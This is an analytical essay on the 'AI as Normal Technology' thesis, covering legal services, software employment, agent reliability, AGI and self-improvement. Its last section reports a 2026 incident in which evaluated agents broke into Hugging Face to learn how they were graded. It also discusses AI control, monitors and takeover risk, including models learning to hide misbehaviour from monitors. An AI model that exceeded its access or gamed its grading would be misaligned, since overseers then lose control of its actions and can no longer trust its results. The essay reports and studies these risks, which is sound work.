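Professional rules are another bottleneck. American states allow only lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that does so breaks the rule. These rules limit who can help people sued over debts, more than 70 per cent of whom lose because they never respond, even though responding is fairly simple and many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form, but defendants must decide whether to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay.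 A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and won a court order protecting them, but an appeals court overturned the order.

Judges are the last bottleneck. Curl and colleagues cite a scholar who expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold. Courts would then have to take longer to decide cases, delegate more, or make it harder to sue.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology questioned whether this escalation would cancel out consumers' gains, and the debt cases support the reader. Collectors already file lawsuits cheaply and in bulk, while most defendants do nothing. A tool that got defendants to reply would change many outcomes before any escalation began. Curl and colleagues also exempt work with no opponent, such as planning an estate, and expect AI to help small firms with administration. In one study, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work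 in an eight-hour day. The escalation argument is strongest for disputes between well-funded parties and much weaker for people who now have no lawyer.

They discuss a range of reforms without committing themselves to any one of them:

- States could license a new tier of providers below lawyers, as seven have done, or let non-lawyers and AI systems offer every service except representation in court.
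- They could let outsiders own law firms, which might then handle billing and marketing on a large scale.
- Judges could appoint neutral experts, and neutral managers for discovery, so that each side has less to gain from outspending the other.
- Parties who both agree could take a dispute to an AI arbitrator, which would leave human judges more time for other cases.
- Legislatures could pay for more judges.

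Utah and Arizona have already loosened their rules, with different results. In Arizona, the number of authorised businesses rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. In Utah, the number of authorised businesses fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court responded to lobbying by tightening the entry requirements, although the regulator received only 20 complaints in total. Curl and colleagues find little sign of harm to consumers, so the contrast supports their view that institutions decide much of what AI does for clients.

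### Software

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI has not replaced these workers and that better models will not change this. If AI were going to replace workers quickly in any field, it would be expected to do so in software, because few legal rules limit programmers' use of AI and they have adopted it very quickly.

They divide the work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, execute the plan by writing code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has compressed the middle layer, which Narayanan puts at about a third of the work. Simple arithmetic then limits the gain. If a third of the job took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, engineers could finish 1.5 times as much:

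- 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

The limit depends heavily on how much of their time developers spend coding. Studies have estimated that share at 9 to 61 per cent, which puts the limit between 1.1 and 2.6 times.

Consistent with this, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, found that developers wrote eight times as many lines of code with AI agents but published only 30 per cent more releases. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) points out that even a release is often not the end of the process, so the effect on finished products may be smaller still.

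The calculation assumes that AI does not affect the outer layers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more and more decisions to AI, but expect human judgement to shift to harder ones. They also think that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, so the "won't" in their title partly expresses a hope about policy.

They then look at layoffs that companies or the press have blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI, but the company's chief executive said none of them had to do with AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per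 cent had made them because of AI already in use.

New York State has asked companies about this directly since March 2025, on the form they file before a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked the box for automation, for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies may have reasons to leave the box empty.

Narayanan and Kapoor say layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, because firms that save labour with AI tend to hire fewer people and shrink through normal turnover. The essay's more important figure therefore comes from Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of programmers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some of the missing workers have started their own businesses, which the study could not count.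 Even so, a gap of that size would be a large effect if it lasted several years.

AI's effect on employment seems to fall mostly on young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This decline can be easy to miss in national totals. In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology summarised Derek Thompson's evidence, which included unemployment below 5 per cent and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable.

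The three layers help explain the pattern, because beginners do much of the executing while experienced engineers decide and deliver. But beginners also learn by executing. One reader of the essay predicted a shortage of senior engineers in five years, and Curl and colleagues raise the same concern about young lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor promised another essay on who gains and who loses, including by seniority, but their index of essays up to August 2026 does not list one. So far the evidence supports their claim that AI has not caused mass layoffs in software, but it is little comfort to people trying to enter the profession.

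### How reliable are AI agents?

Engineers have to check an agent's work partly because they cannot tell when it will fail. Most tests would give the same score to two different kinds of agent. One completes the same 70 per cent of tasks every time and always fails the others, so a company could give it the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check everything it does. If each agent attempts a task five times, the first will succeed every time on any task it can do, while the second has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding all five times (0.7⁵).

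In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics. They measure consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. The agent that completes the same tasks on every run scores 1, and the unpredictable one scores 0.16.

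The published version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on GAIA, a set of 165 research and reasoning tasks for a general assistant, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Agents often fail at tasks they have already completed |
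| Robustness | Broken tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most cope with broken tools, but rewording still trips up many |
| Predictability | Agents rate their confidence afterwards | Average confidence is more accurate, but on GAIA agents have not become better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | An AI judge looks for broken rules | Newer models break fewer, but wrong charges and refunds persist |

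According to Narayanan's summary, accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but overall reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

Newer models had not closed the gap between accuracy and reliability by mid-2026. After the first draft in February, the team added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All were clearly more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team also corrected an error in the February draft, which had given a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

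The tracker also provides some support for the view that agents become more reliable as they become more capable. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, although the two rankings differ within that group. The most reliable agent completes 75 per cent of tasks, while the third most reliable completes 80. But two tests, one with only 26 tasks, are too few to support a firm claim about agents in general, and a different set-up around the same models might change the results.

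In *New Paper*, their February post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be as hard as going from 90 to 99. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they would worry about how an agent fails unless its accuracy was at least 99.9 per cent. The tracker does not yet include the stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since the last round of tests.

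## AGI, self-improvement and catastrophic risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of AI capability will suddenly remove the bottlenecks in courts, clinics and software teams, although many people expect AGI to do so. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI will give nobody a reason to act.

### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing in May 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run other programs while it reasoned. Several commentators called it a kind of AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not think this was crazy. A stronger version of o3 could beat people at many tasks. For example, it could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. But it would probably still fail badly at much real-world work, and it could not learn a new skill on the job without retraining.

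Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it won't be obvious when AGI has been built, and that AGI won't change the world immediately. In both respects, it would differ from the atomic bomb. People who treat AGI as a milestone often have the Manhattan Project in mind, but the bomb was a sensible goal for that project because an explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it immediately changed the war and world politics.

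Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could tell when AGI had arrived, because each kind of definition has a different flaw. OpenAI's 2018 definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, depends on the state of the world as well as the AI's abilities. For instance, no AI system can do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on people. Other definitions are based on whether a system understands and plans as people do, which nobody can observe directly. Most definitions rely on test scores, but developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it useful.

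They also see little benefit in reaching AGI first. Hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies, so no country can keep its methods secret for long, and in 2025 Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If adoption takes decades, they argue, a lead of a few months hardly matters, and the country that uses AI most effectively gains the advantage.

The essay's main idea about safety is the distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, and power is what it can change in the world, which depends on the access people allow it. When Dario Amodei describes "powerful AI", he lists proving theorems alongside ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can use AI to prove theorems without letting it run a laboratory. The distinction is useful, but it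 is weaker for hacking, because a system that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it.

### Four kinds of progress

In the July 2026 keynote in Seoul, Narayanan divided what people call AGI into four kinds of progress and argued that none implies any other.

| Kind of progress | What it means | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its own successor | Achievable in the lab, with the likeliest early gains in speed and efficiency |
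| Humanlike AI | AI matches the range of human thought, including creativity | Still a very long way off |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Models are capable enough already, but the effects will take a couple of decades |
| Superintelligence | AI leaves people far behind at nearly everything | External bottlenecks and natural limits stand in the way |

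Narayanan compared the field to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands while they are far away but need to know which island they are heading for as they get closer. Toner (2026), whom Narayanan credits with similar points, recommends that anyone who predicts a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research.

Narayanan returns to clinical trials to show the gap between self-improvement and superintelligence. Trials can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a lab cannot avoid them by using more computing power. Other tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Chaos theory describes how tiny differences grow until they make a prediction useless, which is why a precise weather forecast a year ahead is impossible. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction,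 and that people already do them about as well as possible.

Both examples are weaker evidence than the talk suggests. An AI that chose better drug candidates would waste fewer trials, even if each trial took as long as before. The limit on weather forecasts does not show how close people are to the limit in other tasks, and AI's rapid gains in geopolitical forecasting are a reason to doubt that they are close to it there. Above all, the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that one kind of progress make the next much more likely, not that it guarantee it.

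Narayanan's own vision is "co-superintelligence", which rests on his and Sayash Kapoor's view that human ability comes mostly from learning and tools. People today would seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient past, although human brains have not improved. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. The contest that matters is therefore between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and Narayanan thinks people can win it.

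In principle, a person with an AI should never do worse than the AI alone, because the person can always accept its answer. But the person costs money, takes time, and may overrule the AI when it is right. A company whose rivals have dropped the human check will feel pressure to drop its own. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Since he also says that preventing it will take laws and hard work, co-superintelligence is closer to a goal than a forecast.

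### Creativity and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Narayanan's claim most open to challenge in the keynote was that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects problems that had looked unrelated. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Drawing on cognitive science, he suggested that people build their ideas from a small stock of basic concepts and improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, which is why it helps to sleep on it. He said that current AI cannot improve its picture of a problem in this way, but he called all of this hypothesis.

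Within four months the exceptions were no longer narrow. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with two other central conjectures of analysis, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm that refuted a basic assumption of computer science. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, and found no sign that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples.

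Narayanan had argued that AI does best where a computer can check the result, which helps to explain why AI advanced first in mathematics. But he gave creativity as the clearest example of a task that nobody can verify. The autumn's results suggest that when an answer can be checked, AI can often find the creative steps that lead to it. His claim may still hold in fields where nobody can check the answer quickly, and perhaps for posing new questions.

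### From a footnote to a research programme

Self-improvement matters more to the thesis than creativity does, and Narayanan and Kapoor have given it more and more space. In May 2025 they listed reasons to doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, including the cost of computing and the need for real-world data. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, in which case self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they called for early-warning systems to detect it.

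Four months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they set self-improvement aside because it could not remove "external bottlenecks", and admitted only in a footnote that achieving it would make them more likely to be wrong. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made that admission part of his opening argument, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. When Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL in November 2026, the first question on the new lab's research agenda was how to measure progress towards self-improvement.

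This is mostly a change of emphasis. The May 2025 essay already made the concession, and Narayanan still told his audience in Seoul that he was not losing sleep over self-improvement. Only the guide differs, because its main text said the thesis would survive a development that the keynote treats as a possible exception. On that point, the authors have narrowed their claim to roughly what it was in May 2025.

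Others had meanwhile become more worried. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that self-improvement has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the means to slow it deliberately.

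### Can agents do AI research?

Part of the disagreement is about what self-improvement would look like. At one extreme, Narayanan says, an AI suggests thousands of small changes to a model, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI systems.

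In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised what they call a shadow evaluation to find out how close agents are to the second kind. They belong to CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. They asked two teams who had written AI papers to set out their main research questions before the papers went online, so that agents could not look up the answers. An agent then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question and write its own paper. The human authors, who had spent months on the same problem, judged the results.

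The judges rejected both of the agents' papers without hesitation, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what went wrong. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents proposed directions the judges found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. They also ignored the paper's length limits and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

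Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are known for one side of this debate, so they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. These collaborators still dispute whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early ideas. One reader pointed out that poor budgeting and a failure to backtrack may be faults of the software around the model, which a developer could fix without training a better model. The team plans to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer models and better versions of that software.

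Google DeepMind's statements about its own research are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 the lab found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. On 29 November *The News International* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The lab's view or circumstances may have changed in a month, but it is at least as likely that the two statements use the term in different senses, which is the confusion Narayanan described.

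Even fully capable research agents might not set off an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that also caps what software engineers gain from faster coding. They write that a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do would bring only a small gain overall if many bottlenecks remained. How small depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up:

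- half the work: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2 times faster
- 90 per cent: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9 times faster
- 99 per cent: 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99/100) ≈ 50 times faster

If research went nine times faster, it would make more than two years of progress in three months. The law therefore supports their view only if a large part of AI research is hard to automate, and nobody has yet measured well how large that part is.

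### Misuse and extraordinary intervention

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, and misuse is where Derek Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they report that Thompson pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many new fields. He therefore argued that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

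Thompson did not define an extraordinary intervention, so Kapoor and Narayanan offer three marks of one:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects rather than harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

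A measure with more of these features needs a stronger case. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and regard export controls on chips as modest.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. For nuclear weapons, this has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical chokepoint, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and paid access to closed ones, then tighten the rules as the technology improved. They recall that in the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption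 software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience approach places defences outside the AI models themselves. Programs that automatically find flaws in software have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for similar AI-assisted testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

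Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that AI may upset the balance again. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to work well together, which the American government does badly. This seriously weakens their case, because a policy that is better in theory may never be carried out. A few months' delay also matters more in defending against attacks than in economic competition, since it gives a hospital time to repair its software before attackers have the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can help in the short run, so the practical dispute is over how strict they should be and how long they should last. Their case is also stronger for software than for biology, where defenders cannot send out a repair overnight.

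### The Hugging Face break-in

During an evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which runs to more than 13,000 words and is their longest piece on safety since the original essay.

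Security professionals mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think both have a point, and that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. Control means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do, whatever its aims. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want investment in better control methods, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that make companies use them. They propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as a key way to set the pace of development. For specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, they propose separate defences.

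Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the point about liability more forcefully in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents could give OpenAI a defence. They want investigators to examine what managers decided and how the company set up the test.

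The essay revises the authors' earlier position. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem "particularly hard", which Scott Alexander disputed for the AI Futures Project. A year later they say that control is unsolved and will keep up with capabilities only if people invest enough in it. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The guide had located AI's risks in deployment, but these agents caused harm before that stage. The harm was far less than it would take to refute the whole thesis.

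Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incident supports their view. They had predicted that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually, and these agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from able to do serious harm. The fierce public reaction gives companies and lawmakers a reason to act early.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much less reassured. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Forbes Australia*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face incident fits this account closely, because the agents broke in to learn about their grading.

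If Christiano is right, clumsy early incidents are little reason for reassurance. A company that trains a model not to do what its monitors catch may also be rewarding misbehaviour that they miss. Visible misbehaviour would then become rarer while hidden misbehaviour grew, and people would stop getting the gradual warning that Kapoor and Narayanan count on when they most needed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that control does not depend on a model's motives. An agent with no internet access cannot attack a website, no matter how strongly it pursues a high score. But companies want agents that can use the internet, handle money and write the company's own code, and every restriction makes such an agent less useful. Whether control works therefore depends heavily on companies accepting less useful agents while they compete with each other. Kapoor and Narayanan have already been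 too optimistic about this once, and the standards and liability rules they now want as a correction do not yet exist.
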